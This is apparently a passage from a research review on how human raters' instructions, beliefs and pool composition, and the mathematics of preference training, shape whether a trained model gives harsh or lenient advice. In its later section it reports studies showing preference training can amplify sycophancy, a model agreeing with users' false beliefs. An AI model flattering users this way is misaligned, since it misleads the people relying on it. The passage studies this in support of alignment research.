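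The factual questions implied more violations under all four codes, even though the two methods should logically give the same result. The effect was greatest for items that people found hard to classify. The two groups differed significantly on 38 percent of all meals and 63 percent of the contentious ones.

Part of the gap could come from accumulated mistakes, since a worker who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake, and one yes is enough for a violation. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people judging the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. For example, they were less likely to call a dog large when its size could get it banned.

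Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. A third group answered the factual questions after learning their purpose, for example that the dogs had to suit small indoor spaces, but its answers still implied different judgments from those of the people who applied the rule. Asking whether an item complied with the rule rather than broke it made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the item's features before asking for a verdict.

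They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong description is only a mistake. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the pattern across the codes very well. A wrong verdict about someone's clothes or comments seems at least as hurtful as one about a school lunch, yet the gap was larger for lunches. "High sugar" may be harder to judge from a photograph than "short shorts", which would leave more room for doubt.

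The researchers then trained models on each set of labels, using an existing image model for the photographs and a small language model for the comments. They tested the models on new items against the verdicts of people who had applied the rule. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations under all four codes, though the loss of accuracy was less statistically certain for comments. On average, using factual labels did as much damage as randomly corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. For comments, switching from factual labels to the verdicts of people who had applied the rule improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1 percent.

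These models only sort items into violations and non-violations, so they don't show what would happen to a chatbot's advice. They also concern whether someone broke a rule, which comes before any question of punishment. But they are direct evidence that training can pass on a difference in harshness that comes entirely from the instructions, and the developer might never notice. This could easily happen with rubrics made up of factual questions.

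### Raters who disagree with themselves

The same rater may give different answers on different occasions, even when the wording stays the same. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and one rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. One of them rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version of it 0.

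Scores from the same rater differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of the 683 closely matched pairs from PRISM. In a robustness check that counted far more pairs, the share was about 55 percent. The figure for PluriHarms was 36 percent, but four of its seven pairs of requests differed in meaning as well as wording, so some of those raters had good reason to change their scores. Among the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

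The researchers argue that many ratings don't express a preference. In survey research, a "non-attitude" is an answer from someone who has no opinion, and a "constructed preference" is one made up on the spot from whatever stands out. In 44 cases, a PRISM rater scored an identical exchange twice and gave clearly different scores. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, mostly about greetings and simple facts, and 14 as constructed preferences. Only four of the 44 exchanges involved contested values, and three of those were classified as constructed preferences. We might expect the same of a rater who has never thought about how to treat a dishonest employee, but four cases are too few to establish anything.

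Averaging many raters would remove most of this inconsistency if it were random, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, 17 verdicts changed when only consistent raters took part and 11 changed when only inconsistent ones did, but the paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the percentage.

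The measure behind this result also has a problem. It counts raters as inconsistent if their scores vary a lot within one theme relative to how much they vary overall. A rater who gives a question about shoplifting statistics a 5 and a request for a robbery plan a 95 has made a sensible distinction, but it would raise his inconsistency score, while someone who rates everything to do with theft at 90 would look consistent. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may therefore be drawing finer distinctions, and a developer who removed them would be selecting for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

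### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that long exposure to disturbing material, high workloads and poor support could also change which answers raters prefer. They propose a method for testing this but report no data from preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, who do related work, sometimes for the same contractors.

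Their calculation uses invented inputs, but it shows why the idea deserves a test. Suppose that raters would normally split evenly between two answers, that a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and that strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the first answer. The overall share choosing it rises by a fifth of 15 points, from 50 to 53 percent. A reward model that fitted this share exactly would score the first answer about 0.12 higher than the second (the natural logarithm of 53/47), instead of scoring them equally. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the three-point shift, because the raters' errors all favor the first answer.

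Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, especially when the user is in distress. They make no prediction about punishment. An exhausted rater might sympathise with the employee who took the money or with the manager who lost it, so we can't say whether strain would make the label harsher or more lenient.

### The till case, asked differently

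In the simple model of the till case, a rater's label depends on whether he wants a severity above or below 4, the midpoint between the two answers. A rater who wants a 1 will pick the lenient answer under almost any wording, but one who wants a 3.5 needs only a small shift to pick the harsher one. The studies suggest how various changes might shift his preference, but none tested this case.

| Change to the task | Example | Likely effect on the label |
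|---|---|---|
| Method | The rater tells a supervisor his choice instead of clicking on it | Perhaps fewer severe labels |
| Alternative | The other answer is "let it go" instead of a warning and repayment | More severe labels |
| Fact about the conduct | The employee has stolen before | More severe labels, and more agreement |
| Fact about the person | The employee is in the country unlawfully | More severe labels, mainly from conservative raters |
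| Evidence about deterrence | The instructions say that harsher penalties don't reduce staff theft | Fewer severe labels, mainly from raters who care about prevention |
| Facts instead of the rule | The rater ticks whether she took money and whether she had permission, and a formula decides if she broke the rules | More findings of misconduct, especially if she says she meant to pay it back |
| Repetition or rewording | The rater sees the case again a week later, in slightly different words | Either label, if his view is weak or near the midpoint |
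| Strain | The rater has spent the morning on violent material | Unknown |

Some of these effects could be larger than the effect of choosing different raters. The summary in Rose and colleagues' experiment lowered support for doubling sentences by about one standard deviation. If it had the same effect on the till case, and raters would otherwise split evenly, the share picking the severe answer would fall from 50 to about 16 percent. That is well below the 27 percent estimated for raters one standard deviation more liberal than average. The 16 percent is probably too low, because of the wording of the experiment's question and because the manager may care more about trust than deterrence. Still, if two groups of raters differ in harshness, a developer should first check that both read the same instructions and chose between the same answers.

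## Do raters' beliefs show in the labels they give?

Raters' moral and political beliefs show in their labels, but the effects are usually small and can reverse between cases. No known study has measured how punitive raters are and then asked them to choose between harsh and lenient advice. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people judged whether comments were offensive, whether requests to a chatbot were harmful, or whether an online attack on a celebrity went too far.

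### Who the raters are

Most of the early raters were crowdworkers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. In almost all of them, researchers hired people through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. OpenAI used Scale AI for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method later chatbots copied. Researchers also did some of the work themselves, such as writing example prompts or evaluating answers.

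Public datasets now include more information about their raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones.

| Dataset | Raters | Raters per prompt | Balanced by age, gender and ethnicity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) | 115 | 1 | No |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 1 | Only a subset of 473, for the US and UK |
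| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts | Only a subset of 2,215, for the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |

A large pool of raters can still represent a population poorly. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to draw a panel from PRISM's raters that resembled American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that came within 10 percent of every target had 145 people, about a tenth of the raters. The targets did not include politics, so this panel could still have been much more liberal or conservative than the country.

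Other recent datasets vary a lot in what they record. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) recruited 599 people from more than 20 countries through Prolific. *ToxiREX* (2026) lists its annotators' politics and religion, but they are all university staff and students. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had six people in Germany label anti-immigrant comments. It did not screen these annotators for political views, which the paper calls a limitation. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) collected details of its annotators' backgrounds, but had only one annotator each for English, Italian and Persian. Its data therefore can't show whether an unusual Persian label reflects Persian speakers in general or just that annotator.

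Some feedback comes from volunteers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare two anonymous models' answers.

Outsiders know much less about the people who rate current commercial models. Sana and colleagues point out that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics, and Lambert says that companies treat their own preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore usually can't find out how old, educated or conservative a company's raters are, let alone how punitive.

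### Judging attacks on celebrities

"Cancelling" a public figure means withdrawing support from them over something offensive they said or did, often while publicly shaming them. The Canceling Attitudes Detection dataset (CADE) is the most relevant of these datasets to punitiveness because cancelling is an informal punishment.

*That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) introduces CADE, a dataset of 11,935 annotations of 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities. The annotators were 57 volunteers: 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. For each celebrity, they read a summary of the controversy and watched a short news report. They then marked whether each comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or did neither, and rated it from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). "Cancel her", a comment about Ellen DeGeneres, got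 a 3.

Before they started, the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about how much weight they gave to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Lo and colleagues used the answers to sort the volunteers into two groups. The 16 people in the smaller group scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity than the other 41.

Both groups gave the comments an average rating of 2.03. They differed only when the researchers looked at each celebrity separately.

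| Celebrity | Controversy | Average from the 41 | Average from the 16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen DeGeneres | Accusations of a toxic workplace | 2.05 | 2.27 | +0.22 |
| Halle Bailey | Her casting as the Little Mermaid | 1.77 | 1.90 | +0.13 |
| Kanye West | Antisemitic remarks | 1.76 | 1.71 | −0.05 |
| J. K. Rowling | Remarks about transgender people | 2.12 | 2.06 | −0.06 |
| Andrew Tate | Accusations of sexual assault | 1.78 | 1.66 | −0.12 |
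| Lizzo | Accusations of harassment | 2.72 | 2.59 | −0.13 |

Lo and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two groups for four of the six celebrities. They conclude that moral outlook drives disagreement about particular celebrities more than gender or occupation does. If they are right, a developer who compared only overall averages would wrongly decide that moral outlook made no difference.

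The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. The largest difference is 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. The significance tests treat every label as independent, but each volunteer rated about 35 comments per celebrity, so a few unusually strict people among the 16 could produce a significant result by themselves. Each volunteer also saw only one of ten batches of comments, so the two groups may not have judged the same mix. Of the 33 volunteers who gave feedback, eight said filling in the moral questionnaire had influenced their ratings.

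The ratings are also unclear evidence of what volunteers think about punishment. A volunteer who gives a 4 is condemning the comment rather than the celebrity. Someone who finds "Cancel her" unacceptable may think DeGeneres deserves no punishment, that she deserves one but not from strangers on YouTube, or that people should be polite. Most of the comments about Rowling defended her, yet volunteers found them less acceptable than the comments about West or Tate. Lo and colleagues suggest this is because her defenders attacked the actors who had criticised her. Bailey had done nothing wrong, since the controversy was about a Black actress playing a character who was white in the original cartoon.

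The volunteers agreed much more about whether a comment was attacking or defending than about whether it was acceptable. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 for attacking or defending and 0.22 for acceptability, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Raters in the till case might similarly agree that one answer is harsher but disagree about whether the harshness is justified.

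### Moral values and offensive language

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in a much larger study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, which recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 social media comments on a five-point scale and then filled in a newer version of the moral questionnaire. Half also received a definition of extremely offensive language.

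People in the Arab countries gave the highest ratings, averaging 1.19, and people in Oceania and East Asia (a group that included Vietnam) gave the lowest, averaging 0.80. The differences between regions were somewhat smaller among people who had received the definition, which suggests that clearer instructions can reduce the influence of raters' backgrounds without removing it.

Moral values also made a difference. Care, the value of protecting others from physical and emotional harm, was scored from 1 to 5. People who scored one point above their country's average for care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on average. For purity, the figure was 0.05. The difference for care is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, since ratings within a region typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5.

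In Davani and colleagues' study, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for country and 0.7 percent for region. They conclude, partly from these figures, that moral values matter far more than region or country. But moral values can explain only a small part of the 39.5 percent, which includes every lasting difference between people, such as a habit of avoiding the top of the scale.

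We also can't infer punitiveness directly from a high care score. A rater who cares a great deal about protecting people might be strict about insults and still want the employee who took 400 dollars to be treated gently.

### Political views

In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that the effect of politics depends on what raters are judging. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reports that more conservative raters in that study found anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but found posts in African American English more toxic. Because these differences go in opposite directions, they could have cancelled out in an overall measure of how often conservatives use the label "toxic".

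More recent results are also mixed. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had people label social media posts about American elections and measured the links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. Political ideology was most strongly linked to labelling a post as speculation (0.27). Party was only weakly linked to labelling a post as a conspiracy theory (0.07). Republicans used the "hate speech" label more than other groups.

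In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of a model's answers, so their results are more relevant to preference training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. Conservatives rated the answers about 27 percent higher than liberals did for emotional awareness and about 28 percent higher for sensitivity. These figures come from a statistical model of ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. Political views had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness, but men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did.

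For the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were. Liberal, male and more educated raters tended to see less harm, while people who had experienced more abuse online saw more. But ten demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when combinations of traits were included. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3 percent.

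The comparison somewhat understates the influence of raters' traits because, as Li and colleagues note, most of the variation was between requests, which limited what any description of the raters could explain. They had deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous. In the till case, two raters who judge the same pair of answers read the same text, so only differences in the raters or their circumstances can explain why they choose differently.

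### What remains after accounting for individuals

Some reported effects of raters' backgrounds may come from poor statistics. Suppose one strict 60-year-old rates 50 comments. An analysis that counts every label separately will treat these as 50 pieces of evidence that older people are strict, even though they all come from one person. CADE's significance tests have this problem.

Maurer and colleagues reanalysed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language with a method that accounts for how strict each rater is and how each comment tends to be rated. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. One of these was POPQUORN, where an earlier analysis had found demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues think the differences may have disappeared because their analysis accounted for individual raters.

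Ratings sometimes varied with a combination of rater characteristics. In one of those two datasets, older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, a pattern that would not show up in an analysis of age alone.

Maurer and colleagues split the raters in the third dataset, which Davani and colleagues had collected, into two random halves and analysed each half separately. Care was the only characteristic with a clear effect by itself in both halves. Only about half of all the effects they found, including those of combinations of characteristics, appeared in both, even though the two groups had similar backgrounds and judged the same comments. A developer who replaced one pool of raters with another of similar background could therefore still get somewhat different labels.

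In the fourth dataset, the only rater characteristics that consistently predicted toxicity ratings were the raters' opinions of the specific comment. People who thought a comment should be removed also rated it as more toxic. Removal is a mild sanction, so people who favour a sanction may see the offence as worse. The result is only weak evidence for this, because the raters were answering two very similar questions about the same comment.

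This method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so an effect it doesn't detect may still exist. Small effects can matter when there are thousands of raters.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) provides further evidence against large group differences, and its task is closer to the till case. Ten people per scenario chose the better of two actions, giving about 23,000 answers. All the demographic groups recorded showed a consistent tendency to choose actions that reflected a particular trait. This doesn't rule out an effect of beliefs, because people of the same age and sex can have very different views about punishment.

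Individual raters seem to have consistent labelling habits. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral values such as fairness and loyalty. A standard model that ignored who was labelling predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 62.6 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are correct). Learning each annotator's general tendency to use each label raised the score to 66.8, and learning a more detailed pattern for each annotator raised it to 72.8. Much of the disagreement was therefore predictable from who was labelling.

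But a consistent habit may reflect how a rater interprets a word rather than a moral belief. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could apply their own meaning consistently. If punitive raters chose the police report more often, a developer would still need to check whether they thought it was fairer or just more practical.

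### The format and the available answers

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether changing the task format changes which answers people disagree about. They gave 33 computer science students 720 conversations from Anthropic's dataset, each with two possible answers. The students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the two directly. Two students judged each pair.

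The students mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement was only 0.2. A student's preferences in the two formats matched 60 percent of the time, barely more often than those of two different students who compared the same answers directly (59 percent). If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, the figures rise to 88 and 81 percent.

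Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task's design than on the particular answers. But with only two students per pair, chance strongly affects how much they disagree, which would lower the correlation even if some pairs really were divisive in both formats. The study also didn't measure the students' beliefs, so it can't show whether format matters more than beliefs do. It does show that a developer who finds disagreement in one format can't assume the same cases will be contentious in another.

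Raters' beliefs also can't show in their labels if the answers they compare don't differ in a relevant way. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then examined 21 language models' answers to the same everyday questions. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of a model's four answers leaned towards traditional values or put economic and physical security first, so a religious rater and a secular one would have had little to disagree about when comparing them.

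The same could happen with punishment if a model's answers about the till all recommended a warning.

### How a change of pool can flip the majority

A group's average can be a poor guide to any one of its members and still matter a great deal when the group makes up much of the pool. Suppose that 70 percent of group A prefer the severe answer in the till case, compared with 40 percent of group B. (These figures are invented.) If 60 percent of the raters come from group A and 40 percent from group B, the share who prefer the severe answer is

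0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 40% = 58%.

If the company then changes its recruitment so that 30 percent come from group A and 70 percent from group B, the share is

0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 40% = 49%.

The majority label has changed, although no rater changed their mind. This happens when group A's share of the raters crosses one third.

Knowing a rater's group would still not help much in predicting that rater's choice. In the first pool, always guessing "severe" would be right 58 percent of the time. Guessing "severe" for group A and "lenient" for group B would be right 66 percent of the time. Group membership explains only about 9 percent of the variance in choices.

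Averaging many raters' labels cancels out most individual differences, but not differences between groups. In Davani and colleagues' data, region accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variance in ratings, yet replacing raters from Oceania with raters from the Arab countries would raise the average rating by about 0.39 points, or nearly half of Oceania's average.

Whether a case's label changes depends on how many raters judge it. The table shows the chance of a severe label if the company picks raters at random from each pool.

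| Raters who judge the case | First pool (58% prefer severe) | Second pool (49% prefer severe) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | 49% |
| Majority of five | 65% | 48% |
| Majority of 1,001 | Over 99% | 26% |

The invented 30-point gap between the groups is probably too large. If group membership explained about 2 percent of the variance, as raters' traits did in PluriHarms, the gap would be about 15 points in an evenly divided pool. The same change in recruitment would then move the overall share by only 4.5 points, for example from 51.5 to 47 percent. A shift of that size would change the majority only where raters are already almost evenly split.

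Real changes to a rater pool can also flip majority labels. This happened when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, although they did not choose whom to remove based on beliefs.

In many datasets, such as PRISM, only one person judges each prompt, so there is no majority label to change. In these datasets, switching from the first pool to the second would lower the share of severe labels from 58 to 49 percent, but this would be visible only across many similar cases.

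## How does training turn a split among raters into a model's answer?

When a narrow majority of raters prefers one answer, training can produce a model that almost always gives that answer. Suppose 58 percent of raters prefer the severe answer in the till case, as in the first invented pool above. Under the standard mathematics of preference training, the model could give the severe answer 58 percent of the time, 96 percent of the time or practically always, depending on a setting the developer chooses. If a change in recruitment lowers the share of raters who prefer the severe answer to 49 percent, the model may switch to giving mostly lenient answers.

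### From labels to scores

To connect a reward model's scores with raters' choices, developers usually use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still presents as the common choice:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

P is the probability that a rater prefers the severe answer, d is the severe answer's score minus the lenient answer's score, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, d is 0 and P is 50 percent. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

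Training applies this formula in reverse. It adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual labels as probable as possible. With plenty of labels for one pair of answers, the best fit is the d at which P equals the share of raters who chose the severe answer:

d = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes the e in the first formula. For the pool with 49 percent, d is about −0.04.

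The fit does not account for how strongly raters feel, so d is also 0.32 if every rater is nearly indifferent and picks the severe answer 58 percent of the time.

### From scores to answers

When developers then adjust the main model, they maximise

average score − β × D

β (beta) is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(new probability / starting probability), and it is 0 if nothing has changed.

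This problem has an exact solution. The new probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, with all the results then rescaled to add up to 1. For two answers, this means

new odds of the severe answer = starting odds × e^(d/β)

Because β divides d, a weak penalty magnifies a small difference in scores. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that this amounts to raising the raters' odds to the power 1/β, and that direct preference optimisation has the same solution. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. In their example, when raters split 80 to 20 and β is 0.1, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

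The table shows the formula's results for the till case, assuming the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. The 51.5 and 47 percent rows come from the smaller, more realistic change in the rater pool described earlier.

| Raters who prefer the severe answer | Model's severe answers, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 51.5% | 51.5% | 65% | 99.8% |
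| 49% | 49% | 40% | 2% |
| 47% | 47% | 23% | Under 0.1% |

With β = 0.1, when the share of raters who prefer the severe answer falls nine points, from 58 to 49 percent, the model's rate of giving that answer falls by 56 points. The smaller change of 4.5 points shifts the model's rate by 42. Shifts this large happen only near an even split. If the raters' share fell from 90 to 85 percent, the model would give the severe answer almost every time at either share.

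Without any penalty, training makes the model always give the answer most raters prefer, however small the majority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 51 to 49 split in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, where the trained model ignores the minority. They call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse".

Sharpening the majority's view can correct raters' errors. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters in Anthropic's public dataset disagree about 37 percent of the time, and that much of this is probably random error. If the 42 percent who chose the lenient answer had misread it, a model that followed the majority would be correcting their mistakes, but if they thought a police report was unjust, it would be discarding a moral view. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases.

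### When the assumptions fail

The 96 percent figure is based on the assumptions that the model has only two possible answers and starts out evenly divided between them, that the reward model fits the raters perfectly, and that training reaches the exact solution. None of these assumptions is quite true in practice.

The starting point matters a great deal. With β = 0.1, the two pools would have these effects on models that began with different habits:

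| Severe answers before preference training | After training on the 58% pool | After training on the 49% pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 57% | 3% |
| 50% | 96% | 40% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 93% |

A model that gave severe advice 95 percent of the time before training would still give mostly severe advice after training on raters who slightly preferred leniency. Xiao and colleagues note that the penalty for moving away from the starting model carries that model's bias into the result, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training changes little if the model was already nearly certain of its answer.

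A real model can also word its advice in many ways. Shapira and colleagues prove that a type of answer becomes more common if its average value of e^(r/β) is higher than that of the other answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so their formulas look different.) When β is small, this average depends mostly on the few best-scoring answers. Suppose that half of a model's answers are lenient and all score 0. Of the severe answers, nine in ten score −0.2, and the rest score 0.5 because they are better written. Severe answers then score lower on average, and with β = 1 their share falls from 50 to 47 percent. With β = 0.1 it rises to 94 percent, because the model learns to repeat the well-written ones. Strong optimisation can therefore make advice harsher even when the reward model scores harsh answers lower on average.

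The reward model won't fit the raters perfectly either. If a dataset has only one label per prompt, the reward model has to estimate the split from similar cases, so its score for the till case may really reflect opinions about shoplifters. If a developer keeps only the majority's label for each pair, the reward model is trained as if the raters were unanimous, and no finite d fits a unanimous vote exactly.

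A reward model also inherits preferences from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B. They then scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. It took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce this difference substantially, and reward models built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Among ten leading public reward models, those built on Llama also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about care higher. These tests used single words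 rather than advice about theft, but they suggest that two developers who bought the same labels could end up with different values of d.

Finally, developers often stop before training reaches the exact solution, so a model that started at 50 percent and was heading for 96 would end up somewhere in between. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping can't remove the distortion entirely, since training is still moving towards the wrong target. They tested this on two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by measuring the divergence between each trained model's answers and its reward model's preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. Standard training left divergences of 2.23 and 1.16, respectively. A different penalty, designed to reproduce the raters' proportions, reduced them to 1.57 and 0.68.

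Some developers skip this optimisation and use "best-of-N" selection, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a 51 percent majority of raters has the same effect as a 99 percent majority. If the model is equally likely to write a severe or a lenient answer, N is 4, and most raters preferred severity, it will return a lenient answer only when all four are lenient, and so a severe one 94 percent of the time. If only 49 percent of raters preferred severity, it would return a severe answer 6 percent of the time.

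Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to test whether the reward model's leaning predicts how behaviour changes. They studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of questions. On those questions, the model agreed with users more often as N increased, while on the others it corrected them more often. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but nobody has run the same test on punishment.

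### Whose opinions trained models match

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early study, found signs of both the raters' influence and this sharpening. The researchers gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, a collection they called OpinionQA. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. They scored each match from 0, for distributions as far apart as possible, to 1, for identical ones. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, with its text-davinci-003, which did.

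| Group | Match with davinci | Match with text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Text-davinci-003 matched all four groups less well than davinci did, but the loss was smaller for liberals and high earners. This result is often summarized as feedback making OpenAI's models resemble liberal, educated and wealthy people, which leaves out the overall decline. The match worsened partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, whereas people in any group disagree with each other. The groups it matched best resembled the raters OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and had college degrees. However, Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI has not disclosed who rated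 its commercial models, and a feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, showed no such shift.

These models are now several generations old. Their answers also can't show what the reward models had learned, because they depend on the starting model and the penalty too. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined reward models directly. She had seven public ones score each possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into percentages with the same formula that gives a model's answers when β = 1 and the starting model gives every answer equal probability.

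How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. But the seven models largely agreed on which groups they matched better, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order. Overall, they came closest to people in the American South and people with less formal education. This finding is less certain because the models agreed less on how to rank education groups (0.42) and regions (0.45) than income groups (0.91). Three of the seven also did poorly in a separate test, where they were about as likely to favour an irrelevant sentence as a sensible one. A reward model that scores all options about equally will match any group whose members are evenly divided, without having learned that group's opinions.

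Elle's result and the earlier one could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The reward models came from other developers and learned from other data. At least one, Starling, used AI feedback, so its scores don't directly record human raters' opinions. Sharpening alone could also produce different matches from the same raters. Suppose the only survey question is whether to choose the severe answer in the till case, and the raters split 58 to 42. With two options, the match is 1 minus the difference between the share of raters who choose the severe answer and the model's share for that answer.

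| Group | Prefer the severe answer | Match with the reward model (58%) | Match with the trained model (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raters | 58% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| A harsher group | 80% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| A milder group | 40% | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The reward model matches its raters perfectly, but the trained model is more like the harsher group, even though nobody in that group did any of the rating. A researcher who tested only the trained model could conclude that the raters were much more punitive than they were.

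### Reward models and punishment

OpinionQA contains very little about punishment. Santurkar and colleagues classify 89 of the 1,498 questions as being about crime or security, but 73 of these concern guns and only four concern the justice system. One of the four asks whether convicted criminals spend too much time in prison, too little or about the right amount. Elle does not say whether any of the four are among her 493 questions. Pew found that less educated Americans are more likely to support the death penalty. The match between these reward models and less educated Americans doesn't show that the models favour harsh punishment, because it covers hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects.

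More direct evidence suggests the opposite. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used three public reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, including some about the death penalty. The models were trained on general preference data, and one of them, UltraRM, was also among Elle's seven. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored about 0.48 points lower (a general effect of −0.516 plus a topic adjustment of 0.033).

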